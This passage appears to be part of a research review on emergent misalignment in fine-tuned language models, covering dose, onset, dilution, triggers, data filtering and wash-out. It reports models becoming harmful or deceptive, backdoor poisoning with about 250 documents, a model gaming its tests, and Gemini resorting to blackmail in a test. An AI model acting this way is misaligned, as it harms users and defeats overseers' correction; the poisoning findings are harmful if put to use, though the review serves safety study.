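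The paper also reports that misalignment appeared after 38.6% of training progress with medical data and 93% with code. These percentages aren't comparable because progress was measured by the fall in training loss for medical data and by the security score for code. Loss usually keeps falling after a model can do a task reliably, so the model could have learned much more than 38.6% of the medical task by that point. The step numbers are the better comparison, and they still show a large difference.

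Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter. Several of their test categories concern harm and human safety, and a model trained to give patients dangerous advice can fail those without having generalised very far. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, provide more direct evidence that closeness to the training data matters. Before fine-tuning six models, they recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose.

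The format of the training data affects misalignment, as does its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as answers to people asking for advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average. Most standard test questions are conversational, so they resemble requests for advice more than requests for code. Part of the delay in the insecure-code runs may therefore come from the difference between the training data and the test questions, and testing those models with coding questions might have revealed the misalignment sooner.

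### Larger models change more

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the alignment gap grew with model size. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Outside researchers mostly train models far smaller than the ones developers sell, so if the relationship holds, their experiments tend to understate the effect.

The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker than the correlations suggest. The correlation for code rests on 13 models, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that one or two of the largest could be driving it. They also had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion weights for GPT-4o. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite effect, scoring 0.97 points better on average after insecure code than after secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate learning rate for each model, so the models received different doses,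 measured in weighted steps, even though they saw the same examples. Some of the apparent effect of size could come from these learning rates.

### Where the curve ends

Misalignment doesn't keep rising indefinitely. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had almost reached its final rate after one pass through the data. Other runs end because the model becomes incoherent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. Misalignment increased throughout training, but so did incoherence. The researchers reported results from the last checkpoint with fewer than 5% incoherent answers, so their figures are for the highest usable dose and may be below the peak.

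Breakdown can also make a model look safer than it is. Under the usual scoring rule, an answer counts as misaligned only if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, so a model that writes harmful nonsense gets a low misalignment rate. Researchers who see the rate fall at high doses therefore need to check coherence before concluding that the effect has faded.

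Harmless data can also cause this kind of damage. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless answers written by people, the model became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps. An early change in a small run may therefore come from the data being unfamiliar rather than from its content, which is why the secure-code controls are important.

### Is misalignment a sign of overtraining?

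Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining. They use the word to mean that training continued after the model had nearly finished learning the task. It usually describes a model that has seen the same examples so often that it does worse on new ones, which can't have happened here because the models saw each example once.

This is well supported as practical advice for someone fine-tuning a model on code. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping at the right checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task performance with no significant misalignment. But the medical runs are a serious problem for it as a general explanation, because none of their checkpoints reached 90% of the total loss reduction without a significant gap.

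In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell, which also casts doubt on the idea of a separate, later phase. According to the paper's conference abstract, the researchers tried to get the learning without the misalignment by training one model on risky financial advice under 29 learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that matched another's training loss but was clearly better aligned, and found none. The small differences in alignment shrank as they added test questions, as one would expect if the differences were noise.

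The two papers may be describing the same curve on different scales. Once a model writes insecure code every time, the security score can't register further learning. In its second run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100% on the task by step 8 of 43. Its training loss could still have fallen over the remaining 35 steps as it matched the examples more closely, and on this account misalignment would have risen as the loss fell. The apparent overtraining on the security score would then be ordinary training as measured by loss.

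*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, presented at ICLR 2026, offers a reason why the two go together. A model could fit a set of bad medical answers narrowly, by giving bad advice only about medicine, or generally, by becoming harmful on other topics too. The researchers found that both solutions exist inside the model. Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general one, and to get the narrow one they had to add a KL divergence loss, which penalizes the model's output probabilities for moving away from a reference. The general solution reached a lower training loss, held up better under disturbance, and had more influence on how the model predicted pretraining text.

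If that is right, a model becomes misaligned while learning the task, because that is the easiest way to learn it, and more training pushes the model further in the same direction. A delay is still possible, because a model might start with a narrow solution and move to the general one as training continues. It is also unclear whether one general solution covers every dataset. Li and colleagues extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from several fine-tuned models. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The argument is therefore stronger for advice data than for code, and the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein describe comes from training on code.

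A sudden internal change at onset would favour the idea of two phases. Earlier work had reported such a change, a sharp turn in the direction an adapter's weights were moving. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026, *An Emergent Mirage*) looked for this turn while training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. They saw a turn around step 200 of the first stage, but it didn't recur when they made the model misaligned a second time, and the weight changes didn't consistently track the model's behaviour.

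"Overtraining" in Schreiber and Goldstein's sense is hard for a developer to avoid, because a developer is teaching a model hundreds of things at once and can't stop at step 30 just because it has learned one of them. The SFT stage of Agents-A1 took at least 2,150 steps, about 50 times as many as the insecure-code runs. If a model learns a behaviour quickly, most of a run that long comes after the point at which Schreiber and Goldstein would advise stopping. How much those later steps matter depends on how many target examples they contain, which may be only a few per batch in a broad mix.

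The competing explanations agree that misalignment should increase until it levels off if the later steps contain plenty of the same data, but they disagree about small doses. A small dose is harmless if misalignment comes from overtraining. But if misalignment comes from the general solution being easier, a small dose has already begun to change the model, and the tests may be too weak to detect the change.

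### Varying the share of wrong answers

Researchers can also vary the dose between runs by changing how much of the data is bad. Ouyang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in code, finance, health and law. Each run used 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. For every subject except code, they made separate sets of obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They repeated each of the resulting 35 training jobs with three seeds. They then asked the models questions unrelated to the training subject, and a judge model rated how "evil" the answers were.

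| Wrong examples | Finance: obvious / subtle errors | Law: obvious / subtle errors | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 3,000 (10–50%) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 4,500 (75%) | 9.5% / 5.0% | 2.3% / 0% | 0% |
| 5,400 (90%) | 22.5% / 38.9% | 29.7% / 46.5% | 0% |

These rates of evil answers suggest a threshold above 50%, beyond which the rate rises steeply. The health table repeats the finance figures exactly, apparently by mistake, so it provides no additional evidence.

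The paper contradicts itself about small amounts of wrong data. Its results section reports that 10–25% wrong data had "insignificant effects on both technical performance and moral alignment". The abstract says the same amounts "dramatically degrade domain performance and not moral alignment". The conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety with just 10% wrong data.

The safety figures support the results section, because no model trained on 10% or 25% wrong data gave any evil answers. The performance figures are less clear. With 10% wrong code, 3% of the model's programming answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. In finance, though, the share of answers rated excellent fell from 89% to 16%, while nearly all the rest were rated good. The wrong data may not have caused that drop. Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model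 on entirely correct answers, and their "100% correct" point is the original GPT-4o. Training on plainer answers, correct or not, could have made the model's own answers plainer.

The threshold is also hard to interpret because the number of bad examples and their share of the dataset change together in this design. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after far fewer than 3,000 insecure examples when trained only on such examples, so the correct answers may offer some protection. But the two experiments used different models, data and tests.

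In a nearly identical experiment, OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of wrong answers, but found misalignment at lower shares. It appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Ouyang and colleagues found none even when 90% of the code was insecure.

The way Ouyang and colleagues sampled answers may explain much of this disagreement. They tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. A model that would give a harmful answer one time in ten under normal settings might never give one at temperature 0. Some models that scored zero could therefore still have a moderate tendency to misbehave, and the apparent threshold could be the dose at which a harmful answer becomes the most likely one.

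### Changes that behavioural tests miss

Internal measurements detect changes at lower doses than behavioural tests do. In the same GPT-4o experiment, the OpenAI team tracked a feature they call the "toxic persona", a pattern of activations that is strongest when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. The feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the training data (300 of 6,000 examples) was bad. The models' misalignment scores were still 0% at that dose, and rose above zero as the share of bad data increased.

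An independent researcher found a similar gap in an exploratory test on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. Bad medical advice made up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of each training set, and the rest was good advice. The researcher compared each model's activations with those of a model trained only on good advice. At 5% bad advice, the activations had moved 28% as far as they did at 100%, and at 10% they had moved 45% as far. Judge models that read the answers to a broad set of open-ended questions detected meaningful misalignment only at 100%. The researcher then used an automated search to find more revealing questions, which made misalignment detectable at 50% bad advice.

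The OpenAI result is stronger than the Llama result because the team had shown that the feature affects behaviour. Artificially strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The Llama test measured only how much two models' activations differed. Two models trained on different examples of good advice would also differ somewhat, so some of that 28% may be unrelated to misalignment.

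Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied the smallest possible dose, a single gradient step. He paired misaligned and aligned answers to questions unrelated to code, and calculated how the first step of training on insecure code would change the probability of each. As a control, he used the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. The insecure-code step favoured the misaligned answers more than the control step did in 69% of 75 question groups. This result fits poorly with the view that misalignment begins only after a model has learned the task.

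The difference was small, however, at about 7% of the shift that both kinds of data produced. A step on ordinary, harmless chat data pointed towards the misaligned answers even more than a step on insecure code did. Most of the shift Nadaf measured was therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, and only the comparison with the matched control is evidence about bad intent. The early signal also didn't turn into visible behaviour. After 375 steps, judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned in the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% in the controls. Internal measurements can be usefully sensitive, but they can also be too sensitive, and a shift in activations at a low dose doesn't guarantee that a larger dose will produce a harmful model.

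### What a null result at low dose can show

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on 500 examples, asks it some questions and gets no misaligned answers. The result puts a limit on how often the model misbehaves, and the limit depends on the number of answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no bad answers among n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a model misbehaves in none of 400 answers, a common sample size in this field, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.75%. If Ouyang and colleagues' models each answered OpenAI's 44 test prompts once, their zeros are compatible with rates of nearly 7%. The real upper limits are higher, because answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they aren't independent. For an assistant that answers millions of questions a day, even a rate of 0.75% would mean thousands of answers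 with misbehaviour daily.

The limit also applies only to the kind of question in the test. Schreiber and Goldstein took copies of their two most affected models from before the misalignment appeared, when both still passed the ordinary test, and gave them hostile instructions, such as telling them to be evil. The early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the copy trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the damage in that model. In Qwen3-235B, stopping early mainly hid the damage. Under several such instructions, the early copy gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy's 52–53%, while the secure-code copy stayed at 21–27%.

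A null result is least reliable as a prediction for larger doses. Every misaligned run in Schreiber and Goldstein's table would have given a null result if it had stopped at step 8. *BLOCK-EM*, an even clearer example, added a penalty during training that stopped a Llama model from strengthening 20 internal features linked to misalignment. After one epoch on bad financial advice, the strongest penalty had cut the misalignment rate from 40% to 2.8%. Over further epochs with the penalty in place, misalignment gradually came back, which a test after only the first epoch would have missed. Follow-up tests suggest that other features had come to produce the same effect.

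A single null result could mean that the dataset is harmless, that the dose or the model was too small, or that the test was too weak. It is much more informative if the same test on the same model detects the effect at a higher dose, because the researcher then knows that the test works and that the model is capable of the behaviour, and can place the onset between the two doses. A graded measure, such as a mean alignment score or the probability of a harmful answer, also helps because it can change with dose while the count of harmful answers is still zero. If it stays flat over several doses, that is reasonable evidence that the effect is absent in that range.

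## Whether mixing in other data weakens the effect

If a developer mixes the 6,000 insecure-code examples into two million others, their share of the data falls from 100% to 0.3%, but their number stays the same. The effect would shrink to almost nothing if it depends on their share, but would not change if it depends on their number.

A rough calculation shows where each prediction comes from. Take N target examples in a run of T examples, with batch size B and learning rate η. The run has T ÷ B steps, and target examples supply a fraction N ÷ T of each update. The total push towards the behaviour is therefore

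(T ÷ B) × (N ÷ T) × η = ηN ÷ B.

The amount of other data mixed in may matter less than whether it opposes the target behaviour. If the number of target examples is fixed, adding other data leaves less target data in each update but proportionally increases the number of updates. Dilution alone therefore shouldn't weaken the effect, although this ignores how the optimiser rescales each update. As long as the other examples leave the behaviour alone, the effect depends on the number of target examples. If they oppose it, the model settles where the two influences balance, which depends on the ratio of target examples to opposing ones.

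### Evidence that the count decides

The best evidence that the effect depends on the number of target documents, rather than their share of the data, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. At every size, 250 target documents were enough to teach the behaviour, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the effect depended on share, the largest model should have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

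Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some dilution. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the result was about the same.

Their fine-tuning experiments avoid the problem because they keep the model the same while changing the amount of data. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the effect of a given number of target examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API. In one set of API runs, the behaviour appeared more than 80% of the time once there were between 50 and 90 target examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000, so the share of target examples needed was roughly a hundred times smaller in the larger dataset.

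Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results. The number of target examples needed for a given success rate grew roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. With natural logarithms, this function rises only from 1.93 at a thousand examples to 2.44 at 100,000 and 2.67 at two million. On this fit, a developer-sized run would need hardly more target examples than a small one. But two million is well outside the range they tested, and they warn that other formulas would fit the same data.

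Even here, the number of target examples isn't a complete measure of dose. The models needed more target examples at lower learning rates, as expected if weighted steps matter. They also needed more when many target examples shared a batch. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on the behaviour to learn it. If so, dilution helps the model learn the behaviour in one way, because it spreads the target examples over more steps.

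### Why a trigger might make the difference

These results are for triggered behaviours and may not carry over to the behaviours that most outside researchers study. Ordinary training data doesn't contain the trigger, so a model can learn to do something odd after the trigger and still fit every ordinary example perfectly. Adding another million ordinary examples therefore provides almost no training signal against the behaviour.

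A change in general conduct, unlike a triggered behaviour, should depend on the share of the training mix that produces it. If a model is becoming a little more deceptive with everyone, each ordinary example of an honest answer counteracts the change, so adding more of them should weaken the effect. This is an inference, since Souly and colleagues tested only triggered behaviours and leave open how much data other behaviours need.

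In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on risky financial advice, sometimes with a trigger in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). The ordinary data they mixed in was general requests paired with the original model's own answers. They then asked the fine-tuned model unrelated questions.

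| Bad-advice examples | Trigger in training | Ordinary examples | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | – | 19.0–25.0% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | Prompt calling the assistant malicious | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | At most 3.6% |

The original model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. In the first two rows, the number of examples stays at 1,500 while their share of the data falls from 100% to 4.8%, and the general misalignment disappears. With a trigger, the same 1,500 examples in the same amount of ordinary data produce a strong effect, and both results are consistent with the argument's prediction.

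The comparison rests on only two runs in each of the first three settings. A system prompt that calls the assistant malicious also isn't a neutral trigger, since the model could be responding partly to its meaning. The meaningless tag is a fairer test, but those runs used four times as many bad examples, and the table has no untriggered run of the same size for comparison.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on bad medical advice with a trigger. With the trigger present, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when training included no benign data and 18.5% of the time when it included the most. Without the trigger, the rate never rose above 0.5%.

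### Dilution can create a trigger

The line between triggered and general behaviour is less fixed than this suggests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the original insecure-code data with ordinary helpful conversations, added no trigger, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result through OpenAI's API. On the eight standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

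The misalignment came back when a system prompt told the model to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. Raising the share from 20% to 90% increased the misalignment rate by only about an eighth in GPT-4o and two-fifths in GPT-4.1. The conversations in the mix taught the models to behave well in conversation but left what they had learned about coding contexts largely intact, so the coding context in effect became a trigger for misalignment.

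The same thing happened when the good and bad data looked much more alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

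This also helps explain why two studies disagree. When OpenAI's researchers mixed insecure code with secure code, GPT-4o became misaligned on ordinary questions at a 75% share of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed in ordinary conversations instead, saw almost no misalignment at 90%. Ordinary conversations counteract misbehaviour in conversation much more directly than secure code does, so making them a tenth of the mix may have been enough to suppress it, though the studies also differed in other ways. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, presented at ICML 2026, similarly argues that misalignment comes from the way harmful examples interact with the rest of the data. It also finds that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure.

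A prediction about a large run based on a small one can therefore depend on the choice of test. A researcher who dilutes the insecure code with other data and asks only the standard questions will conclude that the effect depends on the insecure code's share of the training data and soon vanishes as that share falls. When the same models are asked questions in a coding format, the result is much closer to what we would expect if the effect depended on the number of insecure examples.

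### Ordinary data can strengthen an effect

Clarke and colleagues' main result is that mixing in other data can produce an effect that is absent without it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect, so the extra steps weren't responsible.

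Their explanation is that the first dataset is ambiguous. The name Michael and the task of continuing a number list always occur together, and the model finds it easier to link the hidden trait to the task. The added lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the thing to link it to. They put this into a simple regression model:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of target examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The similarity q between the two kinds of data runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

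Clarke and colleagues picked a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 target examples and no clean data, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. As matched data keeps growing, L approaches a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of target examples, nₚ. In this model, the other data determines how close the effect gets to that maximum.

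The experiments mostly fit the formula. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. Mixing in other data also strengthened misalignment, though more mildly, when the target examples showed a model gaming its tests under a system prompt that asked for this. With the total fixed at 970 examples, the misalignment rate under that prompt was 6.7% when all of them were target examples and 15.7% when only 194 (20%) were, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The researchers found no such strengthening with the risky financial advice, which already had a strong effect on its own. Strengthening seems to require a signal too faint or ambiguous for the model to pick up from the target examples alone.

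This makes null results from small runs even harder to interpret. An outside researcher who fine-tunes on a suspicious dataset by itself and finds no effect hasn't shown that the dataset would be harmless in a developer's mix, where some of the other data may resemble it closely.

### General behaviours at a few percent of the mix

A 5% share of the training data can be enough to teach a general behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) post-trained Llama-3.1-8B on a realistic mix, Dolci, which was used for Olmo 3. In separate experiments, they tried to teach the model to talk about goblins, or to be cheerful, formal, overconfident or keen to avoid conflict. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with no trigger. Each model learned its trait. On one set of standard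 test questions, half of the goblin model's answers mentioned goblins.

A general behaviour can therefore survive when 95% of the data doesn't show it. We can't tell from this result whether the proportion or the number of examples was responsible, because 5% of a developer's dataset is a lot of examples. If Bhalla and colleagues used the full Olmo 3 Instruct mix, they rewrote about 108,000 SFT responses, 18 times as many as in the insecure-code set. The preference pairs were also a particularly strong form of training, since each contrasted a response showing the trait with a neutral response to the same prompt. And ordinary answers conflict less clearly with cheerfulness than with telling users to harm someone.

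How fast a general effect fades at smaller shares depends on the shape of the curve. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the most general effect possible, a loss of overall quality. They corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining data and measured the relative increase in perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts text) on clean text. The increase approximately followed a power law,

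Δ ≈ C·εᵃ.

They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, the exponent a should generally be 2, so diluting the bad data tenfold would make the damage a hundred times smaller. But in their language models, the exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training.

Halder and colleagues then built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. If q measures how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of samples, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3, tenfold dilution shrinks the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 22-fold in the second. To predict an effect at a 0.1% share from a measurement at 10%, a researcher would need to know which exponent applies.

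Their results also suggest that the share of corrupted text doesn't fully determine its effect. At a fixed share, a model sees more corrupted text as training continues. The curve shifted over that time, which wouldn't happen if only the share mattered. These experiments measured how well a model predicts text, so the exponents may not apply to how an assistant behaves.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

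Mixing also changes what happens inside a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, including bad medical advice and machine-written documents containing false facts. They ran each model and its original version on ordinary web text and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The difference in the first few tokens revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated. For instance, when they added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false baking facts, the model brought up cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

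To measure how readable these traces were, they asked an AI agent to work out what the training had been about. When it had the traces and could ask the models five questions, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of models. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The researchers attribute the traces to a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by becoming slightly more likely to talk about cakes in any context. They tested this by removing the difference from the fine-tuned models' activations. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions of unrelated text in two of them.

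On this account, unrelated text should directly counteract the trace, and it did. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents fixed and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Adding 4,000 pieces substantially weakened the traces, and with 40,000, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Two of the three models still largely accepted the false facts, but in the third, Llama 3.2 1B, belief in them weakened along with the traces.

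So one training run can have two effects that respond differently to dilution. The trace appears on all text, so training on any unrelated text weakens it. A false fact about baking matters only when baking comes up, and random web text seldom contradicts it. The subject works rather like a trigger, although this is an interpretation that Minder and colleagues didn't test.

They also found few or no traces after broad chat-style fine-tuning. They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models after ordinary post-training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. The warning applies most strongly to research on a model's internals, because a method that seems to detect a hidden behaviour in a narrowly fine-tuned model might be detecting the trace instead, and a developer's data mix would largely remove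 that trace.

### Filtering Gemini's training data

The studies above all start with a known set of target examples. Developers often start instead with a finished model that has an unwanted trait, and want to find and remove the examples that caused it. If the effect depended only on those examples, removing them would reduce the dose to zero. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that filtering Gemini's SFT data this way often works surprisingly badly.

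The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The researchers considered seven explanations for why filtering fails, including that the filter may miss mild versions of a trait, which then generalise to stronger ones. A model may also pick up traits from another model's responses even when the responses look unrelated to those traits (subliminal learning). Training may generalise from the data as a whole to the sort of assistant that would write such responses, giving the model that character's other traits too. The prompts may not cover the relevant situation, leaving the model to behave there as it learned to in pretraining. Or pretraining may have fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data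 would change it.

To narrow these down, they took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' responses to them. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not with Olmo's original responses or with responses from two Chinese models. So the responses were the main cause of these two traits, which counts against the idea that pretraining had already determined them. Subliminal learning in its usual form is also unlikely, because it requires both models to start from the same weights. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the responses.

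Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a response that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved roleplay. When the researchers took the Gemini data and replaced the responses to the date prompts with Olmo's, the date confusion disappeared. Doing the same with the roleplay prompts removed the blackmail. But when they deleted those prompts instead, both traits remained almost unchanged.

The difference between replacing and deleting examples fits the idea that opposing data weakens the effect. Deletion removes the most obvious target examples, but the remaining 9,000 or so Gemini responses still push weakly in the same direction, with no examples to oppose them. Replacement adds several hundred examples of a different behaviour in the situations that matter. The team doesn't know whether the remaining push comes from mild versions of the trait or from the character the responses imply.

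Smaller studies of AI agents have run into the same problem. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that a disposition can pass from one model to another through synthetic data even after researchers filter out the harmful actions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a second filter based on meaning removed only one of 1,200 transcripts. The models trained on the rest were no safer, showing the unsafe preference 41.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% before the second filter. The increase is probably noise, because removing that single transcript moved one model from 8.8% to 27.8%.

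### Very low doses at developer scale

The Gemini results make it hard to say what counts as a very low dose. A developer may find almost no examples that visibly show a trait, even though thousands of others each contribute a little to it. In that case, an outside researcher who fine-tunes on 500 blatant examples is studying a different kind of dose from the one that gave the developer's model its trait.

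Some small groups of examples did have large effects. When the Google DeepMind team replaced 89 of Olmo's responses to the 10,000 prompts with Gemini's, the blackmail rate went up. Those 89 responses were 0.9% of the mix. Their prompts all came from a safety dataset, and one of the two models had refused each of them, which is not an obvious source of blackmail. Because the total stayed at 10,000, we can't tell whether the share or the count mattered. In Olmo 3's full SFT mix, the same share would be about 19,000 examples, whereas 89 examples would be only one in 24,000.

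When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, but blackmail reached high levels with fewer of them. The shape of the curve can therefore differ between traits learned from the same data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the most influential ones differ between models. If a mix contains only a few dozen target examples, the result could depend heavily on which ones they are.

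Dilution may also weaken an effect when there are too few target examples. Clarke and colleagues trained on 500 of the number lists with batches of 128. With 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, the model answered Michael in German up to 10–24% of the time. With 200,000, when only about one batch in three contained a target example, the rate was 0–2%. They saw no such decline with 1,500 target lists, even among 400,000 clean ones. But in Souly and colleagues' API runs, which used batches of one, the model learned the behaviour even with more than a thousand clean steps between target examples. Those examples showed the behaviour openly, whereas each number list carried only a faint signal, which may fade before the next target list.

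One of Olmo 3's 69 "hardcoded" examples would appear about once in every 244 batches of 128. A simple, triggered behaviour might survive at that density. There is much less evidence about general misalignment. Clarke and colleagues tested a fixed 1,500 examples mixed with up to 30,000 ordinary ones. Their largest mix was about 70 times smaller than Olmo 3's, and the effect had disappeared by then.

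## Whether later training washes the effect out

An API experiment measures a behaviour right after training on the target examples, whereas a developer's model then goes through further training stages. If the behaviour fades during those stages, the experiment measures a stronger effect than users of the developer's model encounter.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) use *wash-out* in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* to mean the weakening of a trained behaviour by later training on unrelated data. Wash-out differs from dilution only in the order of the examples, but that order can affect whether any of the behaviour remains.

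### How unrelated data can erase a behaviour

It isn't obvious why algebra lessons should make a model less deceptive, or less honest, when none of them is about deception. There are two likely reasons.

Narrow training leaks into unrelated text, as Minder and colleagues' activation traces showed. The leak makes the model's predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, and later training can easily improve them by partly reversing the earlier change. It therefore works against the behaviour even when its data doesn't mention it. This pressure should be especially direct when the original model wrote the later responses, because they show how it answered before it learned the behaviour.

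The second reason is interference. The same weights serve many purposes, so an update that improves algebra also disturbs whatever else depends on them. In a mixed run, this damage raises the loss on the next target example and the model relearns what it lost, but this correction ends when the target examples stop.

A toy model shows how much the order can matter. Suppose each target example closes a fraction a of the gap between a behaviour's current strength, s, and its full strength of 1, while every other example removes a fraction b of s. In a mixed run where target examples have share p, the strength settles where gains and losses balance:

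s = ap ÷ (ap + b(1 − p)).

If n other examples come after the target examples instead, the starting strength s₀ shrinks to

s = s₀(1 − b)ⁿ ≈ s₀e⁻ᵇⁿ.

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.00001, values chosen only for illustration, mixing 6,000 target examples into two million others leaves the behaviour at 23% of full strength. Training on the 6,000 first brings it almost to full strength, but 100,000 later examples cut it to 37%, and two million leave practically nothing, because no target examples remain to counteract them.

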